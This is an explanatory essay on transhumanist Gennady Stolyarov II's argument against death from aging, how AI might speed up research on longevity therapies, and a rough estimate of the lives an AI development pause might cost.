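# Gennady Stolyarov II on AI as a means to radical life extension

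## Who is Gennady Stolyarov II, and why does he call death wrong?

Gennady Stolyarov II (b. 1987) is an American actuary, writer and political activist who wants medicine to end death from old age. He is a transhumanist, part of a loose movement of people who think humans should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies. He has chaired the U.S. Transhumanist Party since November 2016. In *Death is Wrong*, an illustrated children's book, Stolyarov (2013) called death "the greatest enemy of us all" and asked his readers to spend their lives fighting it.

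His goal is radical life extension, which means healthy life far beyond today's maximum, with no fixed upper limit. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, holds the current record. The goal matters for AI policy because, if advanced AI would bring treatments for aging sooner, slowing it down would leave some people to die who could have lived. That follows only if death from old age is both bad and preventable, and Stolyarov first argued for both claims at length in a book that hardly mentions AI.

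### An actuary and a small party

Stolyarov spent his early childhood in Minsk and moved to the United States at nine. He studied economics, mathematics and German at Hillsdale College in Michigan, then went into insurance. By 2021 he was a lead actuary at Nevada's insurance regulator, working on property and casualty cover. He has edited *The Rational Argumentator*, an online magazine, since 2002. He acknowledges that he has no training in biology. The science in his book comes largely from Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on the biology of aging. Stolyarov has been treasurer of de Grey's Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation since September 2022, according to *Gennady Stolyarov II*, an admiring profile from the Lifeboat Foundation.

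Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer, founded the party in 2014 and ran for president as its candidate in 2016. When Stolyarov took over, the party adopted a new constitution with three core ideals that no later vote can change. The party supports significant life extension through science and technology, and a culture and politics guided by reason, science and secular values. It also supports using science, technology and rational discourse to reduce existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

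Membership has grown from about 880 in May 2018 to over 4,800 as of January 2026, by the Lifeboat Foundation's figure. Far fewer people take part. In April 2026, 43 members voted on whether the party should endorse a Green candidate in Wisconsin, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin*. That is under 1% of the claimed membership. None of the party's presidential nominees has had ballot access in any state.

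### The argument of the book

*Death is Wrong* begins with a conversation Stolyarov had with his mother when he was four. He asked what happens when people grow up, and kept asking "And then?" through school, work, marriage and grandchildren until she told him that they die. He asked whether they had done anything bad to deserve it. A year later, on a bench in the Minsk Botanical Garden, he asked how it could be right that one day he would no longer see the flowers, or even remember having seen them. Stolyarov thinks he was right as a child, and that adults' resignation to death is what needs explaining.

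Stolyarov argues that death destroys all of a person's experience and memory, and that nothing of the person continues. He considers each individual's life the greatest good, so its destruction is the greatest evil. Most people who escape accident and early illness die of senescence, the bodily decline with age that raises the chance of illness and death. He argues that no law of biology makes senescence inevitable, because it is a physical process and some animals show little sign of it. Research has already lengthened the lives of laboratory animals a good deal, so he thinks people now alive might benefit. He concludes that they should stop making peace with death and work on a cure.

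Much of Stolyarov's argument depends on his claim about the greatest good, but he gives very little support for it. He told Istvan (2013), in *A Children's Book Ponders Death*, that it was "self-evident to me", and concluded that people should fight death "with all our resources". Plenty of people would disagree, including anyone who admires a parent for dying to save a child. Stolyarov sees little to admire in such sacrifices. He writes that the child soldiers in old Soviet war films, who died without betraying their country, should have tried to escape and live. The case for aging research requires only the weaker premise that losing years of good life is bad for the person who loses them. Stolyarov needs the stronger claim only to justify devoting *all* our resources to fighting death.

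"Wrong" is also an odd word for aging, since nobody inflicts it on anyone. Stolyarov often talks as if somebody did. In 2014 he told the BBC that nearly everyone is "sentenced to the death penalty" without having earned it. Calling aging wrong makes more sense once a cure is within reach and people decline to pursue it, because their choice can be criticized.

Stolyarov does not address the oldest objection, Epicurus's argument that death cannot harm the dead because they no longer exist to suffer the harm. He starts from the same fact, that after death "it is as if one never existed", but draws the opposite conclusion. The usual philosophical answer to Epicurus is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had, which is close to the complaint of the boy in the garden. If that is right, how bad it is to die at 80 depends partly on whether a much longer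 life was possible, so the feasibility of life extension matters to the ethics as well as to the medicine.

### Six objections

Stolyarov answers six objections, most of them in a paragraph, for readers he puts at eight and up.

Stolyarov sees no evidence for an afterlife, cannot see how a mind could go on without a working brain, and "would not trade certain reality for a great uncertainty". This argument will not persuade believers who feel no uncertainty, but they take antibiotics too, so faith need not be a reason to reject medicine. The Nevada Transhumanist Party, which he later set up in 2015, welcomes religious supporters of life extension in its *Constitution and Bylaws*. The document also lists the "death-acceptance movement" alongside Stalinism and Maoism among the doctrines the party opposes.

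Others say it is better to die than to grow ever frailer. Stolyarov replies that the same damage causes both frailty and death, so a treatment that really prevented death would also have to prevent frailty, and people would stay young. This is the best of his six replies, but it assumes fairly complete success. A therapy that prevented heart disease but did nothing for dementia could give people more years in poor health.

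Stolyarov is at his most cheerful when answering the objection that a very long life would be boring. Publishers bring out about 2.2 million books a year, so someone who read one a day would never catch up. He would like to write more music than Georg Philipp Telemann, who left over 3,000 pieces. A dollar in the bank at 1% interest would make its owner a billionaire in 2,083 years. These examples show that the world will not run out of things to do. The philosopher Bernard Williams had a different worry, that a person with a settled character would eventually exhaust everything *they* could care about, or else change so much that the survivor was hardly the same person. More things to do would not solve that problem. But if death were optional in the sense Stolyarov has in mind, anyone who reached that point would not have to go on living.

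Stolyarov responds to the fear of overpopulation by arguing that there are more people than ever, and that most live longer and more prosperously than their ancestors did, because technology raised the supply of food, energy and living space. He adds that more people means more inventors, and that humans could settle the oceans and space. His account of the past is fair, but his forecast assumes that invention will keep ahead of population when far fewer people die, which past growth cannot guarantee.

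Stolyarov gives a moral answer to the complaint that the old must make way for the new. He says that "people are not yesterday's trash" and that they can renew their own lives. This addresses the idea that the old have used up their right to be here, but it doesn't address the practical problem that death is currently one of the ways dictators, judges and senior professors leave their posts.

Stolyarov last addresses the view that death after senescence is simply natural. He cites long-lived species: lobsters over 100 years old, a rougheye rockfish of 205, the giant tortoise Adwaita, supposedly 255 when he died in 2006, an ocean quahog clam of 507, and bristlecone pines of nearly 5,000 years and more. But a record age shows only that one individual lived a long time. To show that a species does not senesce, researchers have to find that its death rate stays flat as its members get older,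 and Stolyarov gives no such figures. He also cites the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, whose adults can turn back into their juvenile form. This is a real escape from aging, but a person who reverted to infancy would lose their memories, and the loss of memory is a large part of his objection to death. Still, his examples make it hard to claim that all living things naturally decline on the same schedule.

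Stolyarov thinks most of these objections are excuses that people invented to make unavoidable death less frightening. He may well be right about their origin, but an argument invented for comfort can still be sound, so each one needs its own answer.

### SENS and longevity escape velocity

The plan for a cure is de Grey's. SENS, or Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, treats aging as a build-up of damage and proposes to repair the damage periodically, without first working out all the processes that cause it. De Grey sorts the damage into seven kinds, which Stolyarov lists in an appendix:

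| Kind of damage | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Junk outside cells | Misshapen proteins gather and do harm |
| Crosslinks outside cells | Good proteins bind together and stop working properly |
| Dysfunctional cells | Worn-out cells linger and poison their neighbors |
| Aggregates inside cells | Waste from the cell's chemistry clogs its machinery |
| Mitochondrial mutations | By-products of energy production damage the DNA of the cell's power plants |
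| Nuclear mutations | Errors in the main genetic code build up, with cancer the worst result |
| Cell loss and atrophy | The body replaces fewer of the cells it loses |

Biologists had identified all seven kinds of fault by 1982 and found no new kind in the 31 years before the book came out, so Stolyarov infers that the list is probably complete. The lack of new kinds is some evidence for this, but the categories are so broad that a new discovery can often fit into an existing one. Even with a complete list, researchers would still be a long way from being able to repair the faults.

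The repairs would not have to be perfect at the start. In Stolyarov's sketch a person of 40 has a treatment that returns the body to its condition at 25, then comes back every ten years. The early treatments would miss some of the damage, which would go on accumulating, so each round has to be better than the one before. This is the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new therapies add more than a year of remaining life for each year that passes. (He describes the idea in the book without using the term.)

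Suppose a 60-year-old woman can expect to live 25 more years. If medical progress adds three months to her remaining life each year, she still loses nine months a year and dies at about 93. If progress adds 14 months a year, she gains two months a year, so at 70 she has more than 26 years left, and the number keeps rising. Her life expectancy grows this way only if the yearly gain passes 12 months while she is still alive.

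De Grey thought in 2013 that the first person to reach 1,000 might already be 70. Stolyarov repeats this only as a possibility, and in 2020 he hoped for lifespans without an upper limit in 20 to 30 years. Eliminating aging is the hard part, but if that were done, living to 1,000 would be less far-fetched than it looks. People would still die from accidents and infections. If these killed one person in 1,000 each year, roughly the total death rate of Americans in their mid-twenties, people would live another 1,000 years on average, and about 37% of them would live at least that long.

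### The animal experiments

Stolyarov cites four lines of research as evidence that lifespans can change. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon found that a mutation in a single gene could double the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*. Michael Rose began breeding fruit flies for longevity in 1981 and, by Stolyarov's account, lengthened their lives fourfold. Andrzej Bartke engineered mice that can live for nearly five years, against about three for a typical laboratory mouse. Stephen Spindler put mice on restricted diets in middle age, at 19 months, and they lived about 3.7 years on average.

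He then converts the mouse results into human lifespans of 133 years for Bartke's mice and 99 for Spindler's. He uses simple proportion, equating three mouse years with 80 human years, so five mouse years become 133. Nothing in the experiments supports that ratio, and the first conversion also treats how long Bartke's mice *can* live as a measure of how long people would live on average.

There are better reasons for doubt. Kenyon's gene helps to control a dormant state that young worms enter when food is short, and humans have no such state. Rose's method made the descendants of his flies live longer, but it didn't extend the life of any individual fly. Bartke's mice had their altered genes from conception. His longest-lived mice lacked the growth-hormone receptor, and people with Laron syndrome, who inherit a faulty one, offer a rough comparison. They seem to get little cancer or diabetes,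 but nobody has shown that they live unusually long. Only Spindler's result resembles a treatment that a middle-aged person could start, and two research teams that kept rhesus monkeys on restricted diets for decades disagreed about whether the monkeys lived longer.

None of the four experiments tests SENS, either. They slow aging by changing genes or diet, while de Grey proposes to repair the damage after it happens. The experiments are decent evidence that lifespan is not fixed, but they provide very little evidence about whether a 60-year-old can become biologically 30.

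### Reception

In early 2014 Stolyarov raised just over $5,100 online to give away about 1,000 copies of the book. Meghan Neal, writing for Motherboard, found his plan to recruit children "more than a little bit creepy", though she allowed that he might have a point. Joelle Renstrom in Slate also called the book creepy, and objected that children might grow up "afraid of failing to fix" death as well as afraid of dying.

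Stolyarov answered the general charge in an email that April, published in TheBlaze's *Parent Quiz* (2014). He wrote that many children react to death with outrage and find nobody to tell them that the outrage is justified. He argued that living indefinitely is no more "playing God" than fire, farming or modern medicine, and that most people's dislike of such technologies comes from "sheer unfamiliarity". He wanted to inspire the next generation of researchers and activists. This is a reasonable answer to people who think the subject unfit for children, but it does not address Renstrom's second worry, and his closing pages tend to support it. He tells his young readers that if humanity wins, it will be because of their help, and asks whether they will "give in to the wrong".

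Sympathizers had different complaints. One commenter on *More Attention for "Death is Wrong"*, a friendly post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, reported that Amazon reviewers had wanted less rebuttal and more about how anyone would reverse aging. Another thought adults with money were the people to persuade. Stolyarov had deliberately chosen to focus on culture rather than laboratory detail. In a January 2014 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he said he wanted to change prevailing attitudes toward death.

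### AI in *Death is Wrong*

In the book, machines are mainly a reason to stay alive. Readers who live long enough might see space elevators and underwater cities, and meet "intelligent robots that could hold a conversation" as well as a human can. The same passage describes tiny robots that repair anything, "including you", which is the closest Stolyarov comes to describing a machine that practices medicine. Biologists do the curing, and AI has no part in developing the therapies in his appendix on SENS. He does suggest there that readers lend their idle computers to projects such as Folding@home, where human scientists use them to predict how proteins fold, and he runs his own 24 hours a day for this purpose.

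AI became slightly more prominent in his later statements. The Nevada Transhumanist Party lists AI among the technologies it supports, along with 3D printing and vertical farming, and leaves it off a separate list of harmful technologies that includes nuclear weapons and airport body scanners. By March 2019 he was describing radical life extension as a combination of "nanotechnology, robotics, AI and repairing the body at the cellular level".

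## How could AI speed up research against aging?

In 2019 Stolyarov named AI as one ingredient of radical life extension, but he did not explain what it would contribute. His other public statements on AI are mostly about jobs and danger. Others have worked out in more detail how AI might speed up medicine. How much time it saves depends on which parts of the research are slow.

### Stolyarov on AI and medicine

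In January 2017 Stolyarov moderated his party's first expert panel, which was about AI. According to The Rational Argumentator, he asked the five guests which uses of AI could realistically improve human lives within five years, and whether people were overhyping AI. The answers came from the guests rather than from Stolyarov.

According to a summary in The Rational Argumentator, Stolyarov argued at the FreedomFest conference in Las Vegas in July 2017 that narrow AI, software built for one kind of task, could not take over jobs that need creative human judgment. If so, AI could help aging researchers but not replace them, and the supply of good scientists would still limit progress. This limit looks weaker now than it did then, because AI systems do some creative scientific work, such as designing proteins.

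His grandfather Gennady Stolyarov I, a pioneer of Soviet computing, expected more. In a conversation in January 2019, he predicted that AI assistants would help people compose music, catch criminals and create new inventions. Stolyarov, who published the conversation in The Rational Argumentator in 2025, mostly asked questions, but he complained that there was far too much information, including on science, for the "primitive" human brain. His grandfather objected that nobody understands the brain well enough to call it primitive. The excess of information is a decent reason to want AI in biology, though Stolyarov did not apply the point to aging.

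AI was still a side topic in October 2023, when the U.S. Transhumanist Party held an online panel with de Grey and others on the Dublin Longevity Declaration, a call to expand aging research immediately. The panel turned to "AI's impact on longevity research" after an hour and 41 minutes and spent six minutes on it before closing remarks.

Stolyarov describes the obstacles to aging research as financial and political. In a 2021 article in The Rational Argumentator, he argued that the field will need philanthropy for a long time, to develop ideas from university laboratories until companies will pay for them. In May 2025, he told a longevity policy conference that the movement needs openly transhumanist politics. AI might make early research cheaper and so reduce the need for donors, but it would not by itself change anyone's mind about whether aging is worth curing.

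### From narrow AI to superintelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) explained the mechanism much more fully. They divided the future of AI into three stages and asked what each would do for people who want to live longer.

They expected narrow AI to help most by finding combinations of geroprotectors (drugs that slow aging), finding measurable signs of how fast a person is aging, and fitting treatment to the individual. Twenty candidate drugs make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 triples. Testing them all on mice, which live about three years, would be impractical, so a program that could pick out the 20 most promising combinations would save a lot of work.

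AI close to human level would contribute brain-computer interfaces, assistants that diagnose and treat illness on their own, and implanted devices. These would mostly improve people's care rather than speed up research. The last stage in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* is superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might upload human minds to computers or build bodies by nanotechnology, and bring the chance of death close to zero. The paper presents this part as speculation. Uploading might not resolve Stolyarov's objection to death, since a person could still die even if a computer copy of them existed.

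They hoped the first stage would keep people living today alive until the later stages arrived. The first stage relies on specialized biology tools, which need not be the most capable AI systems of their time.

### Where the years go

A new drug takes more than ten years to develop and over 90% of candidates fail, according to Fortune (2024). AI can save a lot of time at some stages and very little at others.

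Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz discusses how AI can help with this by interpreting large datasets, generating hypotheses and designing experiments. A hypothesis that used to take months of reading might take an afternoon. But researchers still need experiments to find out whether changing the target is beneficial.

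Next, chemists design a molecule that acts on the target, and can spend several years improving it. AI has its clearest effect at this stage. Yu-Xuan Lyu, an aging researcher, told the journal Aging that AI may cut early drug discovery from two or three years to two or three months. One of Lyu's co-authors runs Insilico Medicine, a company that sells this approach, so the figure may be optimistic. Insilico's own record is impressive but less dramatic. The company went from choosing a target to human trials in 30 months, according to proto.life's *Alex Zhavoronkov* (2022).

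Robots can run thousands of laboratory tests in parallel, but cells take time to grow and mice take time to age. Tests can also mislead. Kelsey Moody, who runs Ichor Therapeutics, described one such case in a 2016 interview that Stolyarov republished in The Rational Argumentator. Researchers inspired by SENS, de Grey's damage-repair program, had found enzymes that might clear waste from aging eyes, but concluded that they could not get the enzymes into the right cells. Moody's team found that the cells behaved differently in a dish than in the body, so the test had wrongly ruled out a sound delivery method, and an AI trained on the original results would have learned to reject it too.

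Human trials usually come in three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and the third tests the drug on hundreds or thousands of people. AI can help find patients, choose doses and analyze results, but a trial that requires a year of follow-up will still take at least a year. Regulators then review the evidence, which takes the U.S. Food and Drug Administration about ten months for a standard application. AI could speed up the paperwork for both the drug company and the regulator, but this could save only a few months.

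### What a tenfold speed-up would save

If everything before human trials takes five years and the trials take eight, a treatment takes 13 years to develop. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, that part would take six months and the total would fall to eight and a half years. Even if AI made the first part instant, the trials would still take eight years. Saving four and a half years, or about 35%, matters a great deal to a patient who would otherwise die in the meantime, but it is far from making the whole process ten times as fast.

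AI might do more good by reducing failures in drug trials. If 20 drugs enter trials and 10% succeed, patients get two new treatments. Doubling the success rate would give them four from the same number of trials, volunteers and years. This would require AI to predict what a drug does in a human body, which is harder than designing a molecule that sticks to a protein.

Long trials are also less of an obstacle to later treatments than to the first, because companies can start developing a new drug before the previous one is finished. If they began a better therapy every two years, patients would eventually get one every two years, even if each took eight and a half years to develop. That is encouraging for longevity escape velocity, which needs steady improvement. However, researchers would have to design several generations of therapy before learning how well the first had worked.

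### Protein design and a lung drug

Researchers also use AI to design new proteins, and then test in the laboratory whether the proteins bind to their targets. Even a low hit rate can be useful. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one that bound. But binding is an early step. A protein drug also has to reach the right tissue, avoid provoking the immune system and change the course of a disease. Binding tests are not done in people and do not measure aging.

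Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got much further. The disease scars the lungs, mostly in older people, and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial that Zuojun Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. This rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose, and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo.

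This is good evidence that AI can help produce a drug worth testing further, but weak evidence about how much the drug helps, because the trial had so few patients and lasted only 12 weeks. It is not evidence of slower aging, since a treatment can improve scarred lungs while the heart and brain age as before. The timing also supports the point about trials, since Insilico took 30 months to reach its first human volunteers and the phase 2a results were published more than three years after that.

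### Testing a drug against aging itself

Researchers have known for years that rapamycin, a drug doctors use to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs, lengthens life in several kinds of animal, but they still lack proof that it slows aging in people. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the evidence for it in humans is still "very weak/nonexistent". In the PEARL trial, published the same year, researchers gave healthy older adults a weekly dose of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks and found no significant difference in their main measure, the fat around the internal organs.

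That proof is slow to get because few trial volunteers die in any one year. Suppose 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies join a trial, half of them on a drug that cuts their yearly risk of death from 2% to 1.6%. After one year there would be about 30 deaths in the placebo group and 24 in the drug group, a gap that could easily be luck. After six years there would be about 171 and 138, which is still borderline. A trial six times as large would have about that many deaths in a single year, but it would cost far more, and a drug that slows aging may need several years to make much difference.

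Nir Barzilai, a physician who studies aging, and his colleagues designed a trial called TAME to address this problem. They proposed to give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. They would count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia as well as deaths, because all these events together add up faster than deaths alone. Even this design would take most of the eight years in the example above, and the group has spent years trying to raise the money.

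A reliable measure of biological age would help much more. Researchers have built "aging clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age from blood chemistry or chemical marks on DNA, and AI is well suited to building better ones. If drugs that lowered this estimate also reliably lengthened life, a trial could take one year instead of six. But establishing that link would itself take long trials. Similar shortcuts have failed before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

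### Are there enough data?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that people who expect superintelligence to cure aging within a few years have misunderstood why recent AI works. Language and image models learned from billions of examples that people had already put online. Nobody has billions of detailed records of human bodies aging, and privacy laws would make them hard to collect. He also points out that AI companies can improve a chatbot quickly because people can judge its answers immediately, while the side effects of a drug may take decades to show up. He would rather spend the money directly on aging research.

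Miller is right about the slow feedback, but he overstates the need for billions of examples. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from roughly 170,000 known structures, a problem closely related to the one Stolyarov's home computer was working on. Useful human data also exist. UK Biobank has followed the health of half a million volunteers for well over a decade, and Rejuve.AI, a company featured in Lifespan Research Institute's *Rejuve.AI*, collects health data through an app for research on lifespan. These examples don't fully answer Miller, because protein structures are a far narrower subject than aging, and observing volunteers doesn't show what an untried drug would do to them.

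The better reply to Miller is that AI could produce the missing data. Automated laboratories could test huge numbers of drugs on human tissue grown on chips, and on worms and fish that live for weeks or months. The AI would use each round of results to choose what to test next, which would give it some of the fast feedback that Miller says is missing. This would probably speed up all the work before human trials and send better candidates into them. It would not show what a drug does to a person over 20 years, and results in worms have misled researchers on aging before.

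Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects simulated trials to replace much human testing. In an extract published by Fortune, he predicted bureaucratic resistance but thought the technology would eventually be adopted. Miller doubts that anyone can simulate a human body from first principles, because biology has no equivalent of the simple laws that govern the planets. A simulation might not need such laws if it was trained on data from enough experiments. Regulators would still want it to predict the results of real trials before they trusted it, and for aging those trials would take years.

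## Why would slowing AI cost lives?

If AI can cut years from the development of a treatment, slowing AI delays the treatment by some of those years, and people die in the meantime. Stolyarov made a general version of this argument in January 2014, in an essay for IEET about why he wrote *Death is Wrong*. The essay does not mention AI, so applying it to AI policy also requires the premise that AI would speed up the development of treatments.

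### A cup of coffee in 2045

Stolyarov writes that his greatest fear is reaching 2045, in his late fifties, and wondering why the world looks much as it did in 2013. In this scenario, young people are no more interested in life extension than their elders were, the economy is worse, and restrictions that grew out of "Luddism and change-aversion" hold everyone back. He and his fellow activists have lost their energy and are nearing death.

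Stolyarov proposes removing the barriers to research. The fewer there are, he argues, the sooner indefinite lifespans will arrive and "the more of us will be preserved from oblivion". Most of the barriers in the essay are beliefs, such as the fear of playing God or of overpopulation. He thinks that people who hold them at best do nothing for life extension and at worst hinder it. He expects money and votes to follow once the culture changes.

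Stolyarov calls death the "Dragon-Tyrant in the room", after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a kingdom that feeds thousands of people a day to a dragon and takes centuries to decide to kill it. Stolyarov writes with the same urgency but, unlike Bostrom, gives no figure for how many people would die with each day of delay.

Stolyarov also compares death with slavery, and considers death the worse wrong. He wants activists to copy William Lloyd Garrison, the American abolitionist who demanded immediate abolition while expecting it to come gradually. Likewise, he does not want campaigners to ask only for a few more healthy years. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a government could free slaves by passing a law but cannot legislate a cure for aging. Laws can still delay a cure, though, and restrictions on AI might do that.

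Stolyarov's rule about barriers is too simple to settle the matter, though, because safety trials are also barriers, and they save lives by keeping harmful drugs off the market. To judge a restriction on AI, people need a rough idea of how many deaths it would cause.

### What the proposals would stop

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Proposals since 2023 differ a lot in what they would stop and for how long.

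The first call to slow AI that got wide attention came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. In the *FLI open letter* of March 2023, it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The pause would not have applied to existing systems, and the institute looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy their benefits. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause "buys us time" to work out safe designs and the right regulations. Laboratories largely ignored the letter, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), so it is very unlikely to have caused any deaths by delaying AI.

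In October 2025 the institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They do not want to stop medical AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes them as calling for "controllable AI tools" in health, energy and education. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wants such tools to be developed rapidly to cure diseases.

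Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a tougher measure, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It has not become law. According to its summary, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The summary has no exemption for medicine, and its definition of superintelligence covers any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition would probably include a general AI scientist good enough to run a laboratory that studies aging, but not a program that only designs proteins, though the pause on advanced AI might still apply to it.

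The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a much longer delay that would hold off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Where Stolyarov and his party stand

Neither Stolyarov nor the U.S. Transhumanist Party appears to have taken a public position on any of these proposals. The best clue is the platform of the Nevada Transhumanist Party, which he also runs, but it can be read in more than one way.

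The Nevada party opposes doctrines that lead to the "suppression of technological advancement". It holds that the vast majority of technologies do good, and that when one does harm, people should oppose the harmful application. The party would therefore seem likely to reject a pause in AI development, but it also opposes any research that engineers new pathogens, because laboratories might fail to contain them. Supporters of a pause make a very similar argument about superintelligence. In 2018 the party added a clause that encourages "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks, although it expects new technology to provide the strongest protection.

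Stolyarov blames politics for lost progress. In a 2022 essay in The Rational Argumentator, he wrote that humanity was on the verge of a "Transhuman Era" around 2015, until political polarization, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine derailed it. He also thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons. He would probably dislike a pause in AI development, but the claim that one would cost lives is an inference from his 2014 essay, and he does not seem to have estimated how many.

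### Counting the deaths

A rough estimate of the cost of delay, meaning the deaths that an earlier therapy would have prevented, needs four numbers:

*lives lost = deaths from aging per year × years by which AI is delayed × share of that delay passed on to therapies × probability that AI delivers the therapies*

The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people died in 2024. De Grey usually attributes about two-thirds of the world's deaths to aging, which gives roughly 41 million a year. The two-thirds figure is more a convention than a measurement, because it depends on how many of old people's deaths from heart disease, cancer and infection one attributes to aging.

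A six-month delay in AI would then cause at most about 20 million deaths. That assumes patients get the cure a full six months later, and that AI is certain to deliver a complete cure that everyone gets. If the cure is delayed by only half as long, three months, and AI has a 30% chance of delivering it, the expected number falls to about 3 million. The half and the 30% are guesses, and the table also applies them to longer delays.

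| Delay to AI | Upper bound | Half the delay passed on | Half passed on, 30% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 20.5 million | 10.3 million | 3.1 million |
| Two years | 82 million | 41 million | 12.3 million |
| Ten years | 410 million | 205 million | 61.5 million |

Ten years is roughly what the AI Futures Project's proposal would mean if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

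Most of the deaths caused by a pause in AI development would come years later, when the cures it delayed would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a six-month pause in 2027 pushes a cure back from January 2045 to July. Someone who dies of old age in 2027 would have died without the pause too. The pause's victims would be the people who die in the first half of 2045, many of whom are about 60 today and in decent health.

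The 3 million is also an average of two outcomes. On these guesses, the pause has a 70% chance of causing no deaths by delaying aging research and a 30% chance of causing 10 million.

Some of the simplifications make the count too low, because yearly deaths will rise as the world's population ages, and AI could also save people through better diagnosis or drugs for particular diseases. But the biggest simplification, treating every therapy as a cure, overstates the loss. If the therapy added five years of life on average, a six-month delay would lead to the loss of up to about 100 million years of life. That would be terrible, but much less than the loss if 20 million people were each deprived of the indefinite future that Stolyarov has in mind.

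### How much of the delay would reach patients?

The third number in the formula is the least obvious. Scientists would carry on working during a pause, only more slowly than they would have with better AI. The time they lose depends on the difference in pace:

*share passed on = 1 − (pace of research during the pause ÷ pace with the new AI)*

Half of the pause is lost if the new AI would have doubled the pace, as in the example, and 90% is lost if it would have made everything ten times as fast. But human trials would limit the overall speed-up. In the earlier example, a tenfold speed-up before the trials shortened development by only about 35%. If that share of a six-month pause were lost, the expected loss would be about 2 million lives.

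Ordinary research also limits how many deaths a permanent ban on AI could lead to. If AI would bring a cure in 2045 and scientists without it would find one in 2075, the ban would lead to up to 30 years of deaths, or about 1.2 billion. The toll would keep growing forever only if scientists could never find a cure without AI.

If a therapy reached people gradually, delaying it would cause about as many deaths as if everyone got it at once, but they would be spread over more years. Suppose the share of deaths from aging that a therapy prevents rises by 5 percentage points a year, so that it takes 20 years to reach everyone. A six-month delay would keep that share 2.5 percentage points lower throughout those 20 years. About 1 million more people would die each year, for a total of about 20 million.

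Access changes the total if some people never get the therapy. The total also depends on why access is slow. If patients have to wait for clinics, money or political approval that would have taken just as long anyway, the therapy could be invented six months later without delaying anyone's treatment.

Stolyarov thinks attitudes and money are the main obstacles to life extension, which complicates the argument from his essay against slowing AI. If he is right, a therapy might go unused for years after its invention, and a short delay in inventing it would cause few or no additional deaths. The case against a pause is stronger if he is wrong and the main obstacle is the science.

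A six-month pause might also delay AI by less than six months, because companies could keep building data centers and improving their methods, then train a larger model as soon as the pause ended. But a pause that depends on scientific consensus and public support could last much longer than its supporters expect.

### Could medical AI carry on?

Supporters of a pause answer more directly that we can keep the medical tools and stop only the dangerous systems. Specialized programs such as AlphaFold and Insilico's software have already done useful work, and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would not restrict them. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post about that statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and argued that a reasonable ban on superintelligence would barely affect AI development for the next few years. General models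 have improved a great deal since then, so a ban would probably affect development sooner now.

If a pause exempted medical tools, and they kept research going at 80% of the pace it would have had without a pause, patients would face only 20% of the delay. The expected loss of life from a six-month pause would fall from about 3 million to 1.2 million. This reduction may not apply to the Sanders and Casar bill, since its summary does not include an exemption for medical systems.

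Opponents of a pause reply that general AI will drive progress in medicine as in other fields. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most others came to depend on it. According to the essay, AI that can replace human labor would raise economic growth at least tenfold and eventually produce most new inventions. If so, exempting biology software from a pause would preserve only a small part of what aging researchers stood to gain. General AI could also plan experiments, run automated laboratories and make society rich enough to pay for the long trials that researchers now struggle to fund.

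The comparison with electricity is unfair to the milder proposals, which would leave today's AI running and are more like a ban on building better generators. One commenter on the essay predicted that even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5% a year as companies adapted it to robotics and other uses. That prediction drew skepticism in the same discussion, but existing AI clearly has many uses that people have not yet pursued, including in medicine.

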